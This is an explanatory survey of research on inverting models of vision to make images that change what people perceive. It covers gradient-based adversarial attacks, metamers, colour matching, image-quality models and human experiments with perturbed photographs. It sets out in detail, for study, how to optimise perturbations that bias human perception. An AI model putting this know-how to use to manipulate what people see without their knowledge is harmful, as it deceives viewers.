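# Whether a learned model of human vision can be inverted to build images that make people misperceive

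## What it means to invert a model of vision, and what counts as fooling a person

A model of vision takes an image and predicts a response to it. The response may be the firing rate of a nerve cell, the activity of a patch of cortex in a brain scanner, or the word a person picks to describe the image. Scientists call this an encoding model. To invert it, a researcher chooses a response and searches for an image that makes the model predict that response. If the model describes human vision well enough, the image should produce the same response in a person, even when that response is a mistake, such as reporting a cat in a photograph of a dog.

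Nobody can directly measure what another person sees (the percept), so researchers treat whatever the observer reports or chooses as the percept. They often use a forced choice, a test in which the observer must pick one of a few answers on every trial.

### From recorded responses to a picture on a screen

The complete method has four steps. First, researchers record how neurons or people respond to a large set of images. Second, they adjust a model's parameters until its predictions match those responses, and test it on images not used in the fitting. Third, they search for an image that makes the model produce a chosen output. Fourth, they show that image to observers, along with control images that have been changed by a similar amount but should have little effect according to the model.

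*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 study in which Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network (a large function whose parameters a computer sets from examples) to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques. These neurons lie in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. Yuan's team then used the network to alter images towards a target category, and both monkeys and people showed the predicted sensitivity. The alterations were easy to see, however, and Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a viewer could have made an educated guess at how others would answer.

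Many experiments skip the recording and the fitting, and use a network that already names objects in photographs as the guide model, the model against which the search optimises an image before anyone looks at it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) did this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Their guide models were versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection. The researchers made their altered images without any data from human subjects. Some human judgement went into the networks, because people labelled the photographs, but nobody fitted them to the way observers respond to images in an experiment. The argument for using them anyway is that networks of this family are among the leading models of the primate object-recognition pathway. The experiments then test whether the resemblance is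 close enough to steer a person's perception.

### The search

Write the starting image as a list of numbers $x$, one for the red, green and blue value of each pixel. The perturbation $\delta$ is a second list of the same length, which the search adds to the first. The pixel budget $\epsilon$ is the upper limit on the size of $\delta$. Let $f$ be the model, $y$ the category of the original picture, and $L$ a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a category, so that the loss is high when the probability is low. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the model's answer looks for

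$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

which pushes the correct category's probability down and leaves open what replaces it. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer $t$ looks for

$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big).$$

The subscript $p$ determines how the attacker measures size. With $p = 2$, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the $\ell_2$ norm). With $p = \infty$, it is the largest change to any single value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

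The usual way to solve either problem is projected gradient descent:

1. Start with no perturbation, or with a small random one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for every value in the image the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Change all the values together by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, or in the opposite direction for a targeted attack.
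4. If the perturbation has grown beyond the budget, pull it back to the nearest point inside. For an $\ell_2$ budget this means shrinking the whole perturbation by one factor, and for an $\ell_\infty$ budget it means clipping each value separately.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\eta$ for the step size and $k$ for the step number, one round of the disrupting version is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k + \eta\, \nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_k), y)\big).$$

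Gaziv and colleagues ran 200 to 2,000 such rounds per image, depending on the budget, and a batch of 100 images took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

The search is also dependable, at least when judged by its effect on the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at nearly the same loss, so the team conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. When an optimised image doesn't change what people see, the model is therefore usually a more likely reason than a weak search.

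Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training of a network: for each training image the procedure first finds a perturbation that raises the loss, and then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a single problem,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

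### Why a person is always a transfer target

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the target, including its architecture and parameters. The gradient in step 2 depends on that access, which no one has to a human visual system. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) note in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that human responses also vary at random from one showing to the next and depend on what the person has just seen. Both effects would complicate even a search that didn't need gradients.

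Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used one such search to make controversial stimuli, images on which two models give confident and different answers. Their evolutionary search tested a population of candidate images, then repeatedly tested new candidates similar to the better ones. Each round used 22 candidates and a run could last 500 rounds, so a single run could test 11,000 candidates. Their human participants made about 200 judgements in 20 minutes. At that pace, one person would need about 18 hours to replace a model in one run, and would give a fallible choice each time instead of a model's precise probability.

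So the search runs on a guide model, and the experimenter hopes for transfer, where an image optimised against one system also affects another. Transfer between networks is common. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier findings that images can transfer between networks with different architectures, training data and even learning algorithms, and that an image optimised to fool several networks at once is more likely to fool another.

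A network under white-box attack is more vulnerable than any person can be, because the attacker has its gradients. Gaziv and colleagues therefore also tested each image on a second network, which had the same design as the guide model but was trained from a different random start, and compared people's answers with this surrogate's. The search for the images used neither the surrogate nor the people tested.

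Transfer to people also doesn't show that a network sees as people do. Reznik and colleagues observe that partial correspondence between two systems is enough to produce transfer. A network may share with people a few features that a perturbation can exploit, such as the texture of fur, while its boundary between dogs and cats still differs from theirs for most pictures. An attacker needs only the shared features.

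### Differences people miss, and small changes that matter

An observer's vision can depart from the pixels in two opposite ways, and inversion can look for either.

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a given observer cannot tell apart because they produce the same response at some stage of the sensory system. The classic examples come from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. If $r$ is the response, two metamers $x$ and $x'$ satisfy $r(x) = r(x')$ although $x \neq x'$, and the distance between them can be large.

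Models also have metamers, which Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) produced by inversion in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with white noise, held the network's parameters fixed, and changed the noise by gradient descent until the activity at one stage of the network matched the activity produced by a natural image. They set no limit on how far the result could differ from the natural image in pixels. They then asked people to name what the result showed, which is a less strict test than asking whether it looks identical to the original. They reasoned that people can use anything in the visual system to tell two pictures apart, while most of these networks learned a single task, so a network could capture everything people use for recognition and still fail the stricter test.

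In the other case, $x$ and $x'$ are close together but the percept changes. People had seemed immune to this. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random perturbations up to an $\ell_2$ size of 30 leave object recognition intact, and they describe the prevailing assumption as stability against every perturbation that small. That assumption doesn't follow from the observation, because their images have 150,528 values each, and in a space of that many dimensions a random perturbation of length 30 typically reaches only about 0.08 along any one direction chosen in advance. Random noise can therefore almost completely miss a direction that changes the percept, even over a very large number of trials, whereas a search with a good guide model might find it.

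The two cases are easy to confuse because the best-known adversarial examples, the ones that fool ordinary networks, often contain changes that people cannot see. An attack on a person cannot be invisible in the metameric sense, because a change in what a person sees is by definition one that the person perceives. Elsayed and colleagues make this point when they define adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, without requiring that nobody notice them. The change can still go unnoticed in practice, since an observer who sees only the altered picture has no original to compare it with.

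### The crocodile test

Wichmann and Geirhos give the strictest definition in this literature of what it means for a person to fall for an adversarial example. They take the definition used for networks and replace the network $f$ with a human observer. For any image $i$ and any wrong class $t$ chosen beforehand, there must be a perturbation $\delta$, with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, that makes the observer classify $i + \delta$ as $t$. The limit $\epsilon$ has to be small, because a large one would let the attacker replace the image with a different one.

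They made a standard ResNet-50 classify a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on the perturbation. Each perturbation had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no pixel value changed by more than 1% of the range. Their "crocodile conjecture" holds that no perturbation of this size will make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile. They argue that people rely heavily on the outlines of objects, which a tiny perturbation cannot move. They acknowledge that the answer is strictly unknown and say they would love to be wrong. The demonstration that would convince them is a forced choice between banana and crocodile, with the picture at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and the same perturbation budget.

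They also list what should not count as an adversarial example. They exclude hard images, meaning unmodified photographs that observers often get wrong, because any perceptual system makes errors and these images involve no attack. They also exclude ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck, and hybrids that combine the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. These depend on the particular picture, whereas adversarial examples are a problem for networks because an attacker can make them from any image. They exclude the classical illusions for the same reason. The Kanizsa triangle, in which people see a triangle that nobody drew, needs a particular arrangement of shapes, and the Necker cube needs a particular viewing angle. They think no known illusion is an adversarial example, though an adversarial example for people, if one existed,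 might count as a new kind of illusion.

The definition is fair in one important respect, since ordinary networks routinely fail by it. The proposed demonstration is less precise because it doesn't specify how often observers must choose the crocodile. Guessing in a two-way choice gives 50%, so a shift to 55% would mean something very different from a shift to 95%. Offering only two options also hides part of what observers perceive. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this about one of their own experiments, in which participants who had to choose between two classes could not report seeing a third. A single success with bananas would refute the conjecture for that picture, but it would not show that any picture can be made to look like anything.

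It also leaves room for a wide range of results between no effect and the ability to make anyone see anything. A perturbation might bias people's choices without settling them, work only for some pairs of categories, or need a budget several times larger. Any of these results would matter to somebody trying to influence what people see, even though none would satisfy Wichmann and Geirhos.

### Whether illusions belong to the same family

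Wiyatno and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of illusions. They consider adversarial examples a much older idea than machine learning, and perceptual illusions the human form of them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change its apparent length. One explanation is that people who live among rectangular buildings have learned to see such junctions as the corners of boxes. This habit normally improves perception but fails on an input unlike natural ones. They suggest the same mechanism for networks, whose adversarial examples may lie outside the range of natural images.

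It draws a second parallel with how researchers use illusions to study vision. Some illusions persist when one eye sees the inducing pattern and the other sees the test pattern, which shows that they arise after the signals from the two eyes combine. Psychologists found such methods so informative that they nicknamed them "the psychologists' microelectrode". Adversarial examples can similarly be used to probe a network.

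Others reject the comparison. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) objects mainly that illusions take a lot of skill and effort to create, while a single step along the gradient is often enough to fool a network. But that contrast has more to do with tools than with perception, because the people who drew the classical illusions had no differentiable model of their viewers. *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) supplies such models, as Bayesian programs that treat seeing as inference about the scene most likely to have produced an image, and uses their gradients to search for new illusions. It calls the results "adversarial examples" that transfer to people. It also insists that the model's mistakes match human ones, and judges that convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers, do not meet this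 condition.

The objection about generality is harder to answer. Arrowheads can make a line look longer, but they can't make bananas look like a crocodile. Elsayed and colleagues accept that the familiar illusions don't resemble small changes to natural photographs, but they describe their own altered photographs as a new class of illusions that computer models and the human brain share.

Part of the disagreement is about a word, and the experiments don't depend on it. But there is a real difference in how one establishes that the observer is wrong. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines a visual illusion as a stimulus whose percept disagrees with what one can physically measure in the scene. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one can check with a ruler that the lines are the same length. No instrument can measure whether a heavily altered photograph of a cat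 is still a photograph of a cat. If every viewer calls it a dog, perhaps it has become a picture of a dog and the viewers are right.

Elsayed and colleagues address this worry by treating the label that people give the clean image as the truth and keeping the perturbation small enough that viewers with unlimited time still give that label, so an error under brief viewing counts as a real error. This solution works only for brief viewing, and they say that fooling people without a time limit will require a better source of truth than human labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of images only 32 pixels on a side, often do change the label that people give. It concludes that robustness tests may be too pessimistic about networks, because they score the network against the original label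 even after the picture has stopped looking like that category to people.

### What a pixel budget amounts to

When people can look at an image for as long as they like but can't measure it with a ruler, the size of the perturbation is the only part of the claim that doesn't depend on someone's opinion of the image.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the greatest $\ell_2$ distance between two images is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$, which separates an all-black image from an all-white one. Gaziv and colleagues found a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Dividing any $\ell_2$ distance by 388 gives the root-mean-square change per value, which is easier to picture.

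| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Root-mean-square change per value | $\ell_2$ size |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 2 of 255 levels | 0.8% of the range | about 3.0 |
| Every value moves by 0.01, the limit in the crocodile test | 1% | about 3.9 |
| $\ell_2$ budget of 30, fully used | about 8% | 30 |
| One photograph replaced by another, typically | about 34% | about 130 |
| Black replaced by white | 100% | about 388 |

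An $\ell_2$ budget of 30 is thus a little under a quarter of the $\ell_2$ distance between two unrelated photographs. Spread evenly, it changes every value by about 20 of 255 levels, or 8%. The search could instead use the same budget to turn 300 black pixels completely white, a patch of about 17 by 17, and leave the rest of the picture untouched. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 would not allow this, because it limits the change to each value. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget can concentrate the change where the outline of an ear or a beak would go, so the average of 8% understates how much the picture can change in one place.

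The size of the change an $\ell_2$ budget allows per pixel also depends on image size. A budget of 30 allows a root-mean-square change of about 7% on a 256 by 256 image, but 54% on a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values. Comparing $\ell_2$ figures across studies without converting them to a common scale can be very misleading.

By the same conversion, the crocodile conjecture's limit of 0.01 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ size of at most 3.9. Gaziv and colleagues changed most of their observers' reports at a budget of 30, nearly eight times that size, so their result and the conjecture can both be true. The smallest perturbation that Veerabadran and colleagues showed to people, 2 levels in 255, falls within the conjecture's limit, but it only slightly biased people's choices, which is a much weaker effect than making them see a crocodile.

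## Stimuli computed from explicit models of the eye and early vision, to 2017

Long before neural networks, scientists could compute stimuli that people would misjudge, provided they had a simple model based on good measurements. Colour is the oldest case. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Isaac Newton, who noted that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the same colour as a single wavelength. Later experimenters concluded from such matches that the visual system reduces any light to three numbers. Finding the cause, the three types of cone cell in the retina, took more than a century.

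### Colour matching

Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard* traces the standard model of colour matching to experiments on 17 people. In the late 1920s W. D. Wright, at Imperial College London, tested ten observers with normal colour vision. Each looked at a square, about two degrees across, divided in half. One half showed light of a single wavelength, and the other showed a mixture of red, green and blue lights (650, 530 and 460 nanometres). Wright recorded the amount of each light in the mixture once the halves looked the same. J. Guild, at the National Physical Laboratory near London, had already done much the same with seven observers and filtered lamps. He measured 36 wavelengths and filled in the others from a graph.

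For most single wavelengths, no mixture of the three lights matches exactly. The experimenter then adds a little of one of the three to the half of the square showing the single wavelength and records that amount as negative. Even a yellow of 582 nanometres matched Wright's mixture of red and green only with a little blue added to the yellow.

Wright converted his results to the three standard primary lights of the National Physical Laboratory. Guild converted his own to the same lights and, when Wright's table was published, saw that the two sets were almost identical. He averaged them into a table running from 380 to 780 nanometres in steps of 5, which became the basis of the 1931 standard observer of the CIE, the international commission on illumination. The table is an encoding model that predicts the response to any light. Because colour matches add up, one multiplies the light's power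 at each wavelength by the table's three numbers for that wavelength, then sums across wavelengths to get three totals.

Suppose we sample a spectrum at 31 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10. Write the power at each as a list $s$ of 31 numbers, and the sensitivities of the three cone types as a matrix $C$ with 3 rows and 31 columns. The cone responses are $r = Cs$. Adding a change $n$ to the light leaves them untouched whenever

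$$Cn = 0.$$

These are three equations in 31 unknowns, which leaves $31 - 3 = 28$ independent dimensions of change that the cones cannot register. Finding such a change doesn't even require a search. Take any change $d$ and subtract the part that affects the cones:

$$n = d - C^{T}(CC^{T})^{-1}Cd.$$

The only restriction is that every entry of $s + n$ must be at least zero, because light cannot have negative power. Since cone sensitivities are positive, an invisible change must remove power at some wavelengths and add it at others. A white light with power at all 31 wavelengths can change along any of the 28 dimensions until one of its values reaches zero. A light of a single wavelength has only one value to reduce. For most such lights, no other spectrum produces the same responses, which is why the matching experiments needed negative amounts.

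Colour displays perform this inversion for every pixel. If the columns of a matrix $P$ are the spectra of a screen's red, green and blue primaries, the amounts to show are $w = (CP)^{-1}Cs$. The screen can reproduce the colour if each amount is between zero and full power. *W.D. Wright Obituary* credits Wright's work as the basis for how colour television adds red, green and blue light. A screen can therefore show a lemon's yellow as a mixture of red and green light with a spectrum very different from the real lemon's.

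The model describes an average observer, but people differ. Wright's ten observers agreed closely when they matched single wavelengths. However, when they matched a standard white light, the share of red ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 and the share of green from 0.32 to 0.54. Broadbent attributes this spread to different amounts of yellow pigment in front of the central retina. The pigment only dims a single wavelength, and Wright's choice of units cancelled its effect on the primaries, but it changes the balance of wavelengths in a mixed light such as white. Two spectra that match exactly for the standard observer can therefore look slightly different to a real person. Broadbent also questions the precision of the average white, which Wright obtained graphically from these scattered values.

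### Placing errors where people miss them

Image compression similarly exploits the limits of how well people see spatial detail. A JPEG encoder first separates brightness from colour, and usually stores the colour at lower resolution because people see fine detail mainly through brightness. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a step $\Delta_k$. Rounding can change that amount by up to $\Delta_k/2$, so the encoder uses large steps for the patterns that people see poorly. The decoded picture can look the same as the original even though almost every pixel differs.

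To judge how much error is acceptable, engineers need a model that predicts how bad an error looks. The usual choice is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the pixels. For an image of $N$ values this is $\|\delta\|_2^2/N$, so a fixed MSE is the same thing as a fixed $\ell_2$ size. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared it with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which they had both helped to design. SSIM compares small patches $x$ and $y$ at the same place in two images:

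$$S(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a patch, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The image's score is the average over all patches.

Their method uses each of two models to find stimuli that could disprove the other. Their example is the contrast of a bright square on a darker background. One model defines contrast as the difference in brightness, and the other as that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 1 to 100. A square of 11 on a background of 1 and a square of 100 on a background of 90 have the same difference, but the second model gives them contrasts of 10 and 0.11. If viewers easily see which has more contrast, the first model is wrong.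 To test the second model, one holds the ratio fixed instead.

For photographs the pair has to come from a search. Wang and Simoncelli started with a noisy version of a photograph and computed the gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$ of the two models. They removed from $G_2$ the part that would change the first model's score,

$$G = G_2 - \frac{G_2^{T}G_1}{G_1^{T}G_1}\,G_1,$$

took a small step along $G$, corrected any remaining drift in the first score, and repeated. Moving up and down in this way gave the best and worst images for one model among those that the other scored equally. The controversial stimuli of later work apply much the same idea to classifiers.

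Five observers, one of them an author, judged 200 such pairs, made from 10 photographs at 10 levels of distortion. They saw the original alongside, had no time limit, and chose the image of higher quality. At an MSE of 4, an average change of about 2 pixel levels out of 255, they were guessing. At higher MSEs they could readily choose between images with the same MSE. At an MSE of 128, or about 11 pixel levels, they all agreed that the image with the better SSIM looked better. When converted to average change per value, the two highest MSEs tested, 256 and 512, lie on either side of the $\ell_2$ budget of 30 that Gaziv and colleagues later used on colour images. So even at a fixed budget, what people notice depends largely on the direction of the perturbation.

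SSIM won the competition, but at high distortion levels some pairs of images that it scored equally looked clearly different to individual observers, who disagreed about which was worse. Wang and Simoncelli note that a visible difference refutes the model that scored the images equally, whereas a failure to find one may only mean that the search stopped at a local optimum. Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Group MAD Competition*, extended the contest to 16 models by selecting pairs from 94,880 distorted images instead of synthesising them.

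### Scrambling the edge of vision

More changes to an image are invisible away from the centre of gaze. A neuron in visual cortex responds to one patch of the visual field, its receptive field. Receptive fields grow roughly in proportion to their distance from the point a person is looking at, and this growth is steeper in each successive cortical area. In 2011 Freeman and Simoncelli tested whether averaging within these patches permanently discards information.

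Their model first filters the image for edges and lines at four orientations and four scales, as neurons do in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. It then multiplies pairs of these responses and averages the products over overlapping regions. One number, the scaling $s$, sets the diameter of every region as a fraction of its distance from fixation. When $s$ is 0.5, a region 10 degrees from fixation is 5 degrees wide. The researchers adjusted white noise until its averages matched those of a photograph, much as Feather and colleagues later did with networks. The resulting images were the same as the photograph near fixation but increasingly scrambled further out; in one, a woman's face blended into the spray of a fountain.

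Four observers saw two syntheses of the same photograph for 200 milliseconds each and then one of them again, and said which it was. To find the largest scaling at which the syntheses were indistinguishable, the researchers assumed that each observer's visual system averages over regions with an unknown scaling $s_0$. The difference available to the observer is then

$$d^2(s) = \begin{cases}\alpha_0\left(1 - s_0^2/s^2\right) & s > s_0\\ 0 & s \le s_0,\end{cases}$$

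where $\alpha_0$ is the observer's overall sensitivity. They converted this difference into a probability of answering correctly and fitted both numbers to each observer's answers. The critical scaling came out at 0.48, close to the 0.46 of receptive fields recorded in V2, the second visual area, and well below the 0.84 of V4. A simpler model of V1 alone gave 0.26, against 0.21 in recordings from V1. Doubling the viewing time or directing attention to the largest difference raised the observers' overall sensitivity without significantly changing the critical scaling, which suggests that the information was really missing.

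The model also predicted how hard it is to read a letter between two others in peripheral vision. Observers looking directly at images synthesised with a scaling of 0.5 recognised the middle letter about as often as when they viewed the originals in peripheral vision.

But observers in the main experiment never compared a synthesized image with the original photograph. This matters because, as Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, two patches of white noise with the mean and contrast of a photograph are hard to tell apart, but nobody would mistake either for the photograph. *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited* had already called for tests against real scenes and objected that the original task also depended on memory.

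Wallis and colleagues showed eight observers three images in a row, two of them identical, and asked them to pick the odd one out. They used ten scenes dominated by objects, edges and borders, and ten pictures dominated by textures such as grass or gravel. When observers compared photographs with syntheses, the critical scaling was 0.36 for the textures (95% interval 0.29 to 0.43) and 0.22 for the scenes (0.18 to 0.27). At a scaling of 0.5, every observer did well above chance. The smallest scaling the team could generate was 0.25, which took about 35 hours of computing per image, and some scenes were still easy to distinguish at that scaling. The 0.22 is therefore an extrapolation, and the true value may be lower.

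If the visual system averages every picture over the same regions, the hardest picture limits how large those regions can be. That limit is V1 scaling or smaller, so the link to V2 can no longer be inferred from how scenes look. In a second experiment, the team replaced a circular patch, centred 6 degrees from fixation, with scrambled texture. The four observers performed close to chance in grass-like regions even when the patch had a radius of nearly 5 degrees, but they readily detected the three largest patch sizes in scene-like regions. The researchers suspect that the models lack the processes by which people group edges into objects.

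Broderick and colleagues have since explained much of the difference between the two kinds of comparison. They tested a model that averages the strength of contrast at each orientation and scale. The critical scaling was about 0.25 when observers compared two syntheses made from noise, but only 0.065 when they compared a synthesis with the photograph. When the syntheses were started from other photographs, the critical scaling for comparing two syntheses was 0.114, though only one observer, who was an author, was tested. A search that starts from noise finds only a small region of the set of images that give the same model output, and the images in that region also look alike to people. Unlike Wallis and colleagues, they found that critical scaling hardly varied between pictures, although pictures did differ in how obvious the changes became above it. With a photograph of a llama, accuracy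 never rose above 60%.

Large changes can thus go unnoticed at the edge of vision, although the amount of scrambling that goes undetected is much smaller than the 2011 result suggested. People see the distortion as soon as they look directly at the scrambled region.

### The most and least visible changes

Metamers show only which differences disappear. To rank the differences that remain, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of noisy responses can distinguish an image from its close neighbours. If a model gives a response $r$ to an image $x$ with probability $p(r\mid x)$, the matrix is

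$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r\mid x}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(r\mid x)}{\partial x}\right)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(r\mid x)}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\right].$$

For a model that computes an average response $f(x)$ and adds equal, independent Gaussian noise to each output, this reduces to

$$J(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

If a distortion of amplitude $\alpha$ is added along a unit eigenvector $\hat e$ of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, an observer relying on these responses can reliably detect it only if $\alpha$ is at least $\beta/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\beta$ depends on the noise. The model therefore predicts that people will most easily notice a change along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and are most likely to miss one along the eigenvector with the smallest. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, the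 predicted thresholds differ by a factor of 10.

Colour matching is the special case where $f(s) = Cs$ and the matrix is $C^{T}C$. Of its 31 eigenvalues, 28 are zero, so people can't detect a change of any size along the corresponding eigenvectors, but they can see changes along the other three. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) uses the same mathematics to predict the smallest visible differences between colours, which the matching model alone doesn't give.

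For a photograph, the matrix $J$ is too large to store, since a greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels would need almost 69 billion entries. But a computer can multiply $J$ by an image without storing $J$. Berardino and colleagues therefore started with noise, multiplied it by $J$, rescaled the result to length 1, and repeated these two steps until the result settled on the most noticeable distortion. A second run, with the largest eigenvalue subtracted from the diagonal of $J$, gave the least noticeable one.

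The researchers made both distortions for six photographs and measured human detection thresholds. Observers saw the original and the distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. The researchers varied the amplitude over 120 trials per distortion to find the level at which the observer was right 75% of the time. A good model should produce one distortion that people detect at a tiny amplitude and another that they miss until it is large, so each model's score was the average logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds. The test measured only visibility, because observers were not asked what the pictures showed.

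The first test compared predictions from layers of VGG16, a network trained to name objects, with the detection thresholds of ten observers. In deeper layers, the distortions predicted to be most noticeable were generally easier for people to see, but so were those predicted to be least noticeable. Early layers therefore predicted human thresholds better than deep ones.

The team then fitted several models to a database of human ratings of distorted images and tested them on 19 observers. One model imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. It had separate channels for light and dark spots and divided each response by the local brightness and contrast, which is called gain control.

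| Model | Parameters fitted | Correlation with unseen ratings | Prediction of human thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic four-layer network | 436,908 | 0.86 | Somewhat worse than early VGG16 layers |
| VGG16 with reweighted layers | 13 | 0.84 | Somewhat worse than early VGG16 layers |
| Relay model with gain control | 12 | 0.82 | Better than either network and every VGG16 layer |

A simpler relay model with only one form of gain control also did better than the networks on thresholds, although its correlation with the ratings was only 0.74. Berardino and colleagues conclude that the structure taken from biology kept these models accurate on images unlike those used to fit them. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) uses the same approach to compare the local sensitivities of a collection of models.

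The generic network scored best on ordinary test images but was one of the worst at predicting what people could see, so that score would have been a poor basis for choosing a guide model. An inversion search moves away from ordinary images towards whatever the model responds to most strongly, so it can find errors that a test on additional ordinary images would miss.

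## Showing people the images that fool classifiers, 2018 to 2023

By 2017 researchers had known for several years that a small perturbation could make a network misclassify a photograph, and they generally assumed that the same perturbation had no effect on people. Elsayed and colleagues described this assumption as the current understanding and noted that nobody had tested it thoroughly. The most famous example, in which a perturbation makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, seemed to support it. That perturbation is smaller than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file, so the file can't store it and nobody could see it.

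Some earlier results hinted that people might be fooled too. When researchers optimised a perturbation to work on several networks or from many angles, it sometimes took on a recognisable form. A cat image altered so that networks classified it as a computer acquired computer-like features, and a sticker that made networks detect a toaster looked much like one. Elsayed's team thought it would be useful to find out either way. If people resisted these perturbations, that would show resistance was possible, and engineers could try to copy it. Engineers might do better to design systems that stay secure even when their vision fails if people were fooled as well.

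### A glimpse of a perturbed photograph

The team used ten networks trained on ImageNet, drawn from six standard designs. Many of ImageNet's thousand labels, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", are too specialised for most people, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the dog breeds to get one probability for "dog", and did the same for five other familiar classes. This gave three pairs: dog and cat, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, the team searched for one perturbation that would make the ten networks classify it as the other member of the pair.

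If network $k$ gives the target class $y$ a probability $P_k(y\mid x)$, the search raised the geometric mean of the ten:

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y\mid x) \propto \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{10} P_k(y\mid x)\Big)^{1/10}.$$

Using the geometric mean of the networks' probabilities penalises a perturbation that fails on even one network. If nine networks give the target a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the geometric mean is 0.36. For the main test, the researchers kept only pictures that fooled all ten networks.

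They also put a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, and trained five of the ten networks with it. For a viewer at distance $d$ from the screen, a point at distance $\|c\|$ from the centre of the picture is at an angle $\theta = \arctan(\|c\|/d)$ from the centre of gaze. The layer, which is based on measurements of the macaque visual system, removes detail finer than a size that grows in proportion to $\theta$, up to a cap. Without it, the search could have changed fine detail near the picture's edge, which would affect a network's output but be invisible to a person looking at the centre.

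The perturbation could change any pixel value by up to 32 of 255 levels, or 12.5% of the range, more than twelve times the limit in Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile test. The researchers wanted it large enough to have a chance of affecting people, so viewers could see it.

Thirty-eight people took part. Each sat 61 cm from a fast monitor and looked at a cross in the middle of the screen. A photograph about 15 cm wide appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a mask of ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog".

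The time limit makes a weak influence easier to detect. People with plenty of time rarely confuse a cat with a dog, but at 63 milliseconds they make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small influence can change their answer when they are unsure. A glimpse also leaves less time for signals to travel back from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones. Information passes through the guide networks in one direction only, so a person's visual processing should resemble theirs more closely during a glimpse than during a long look.

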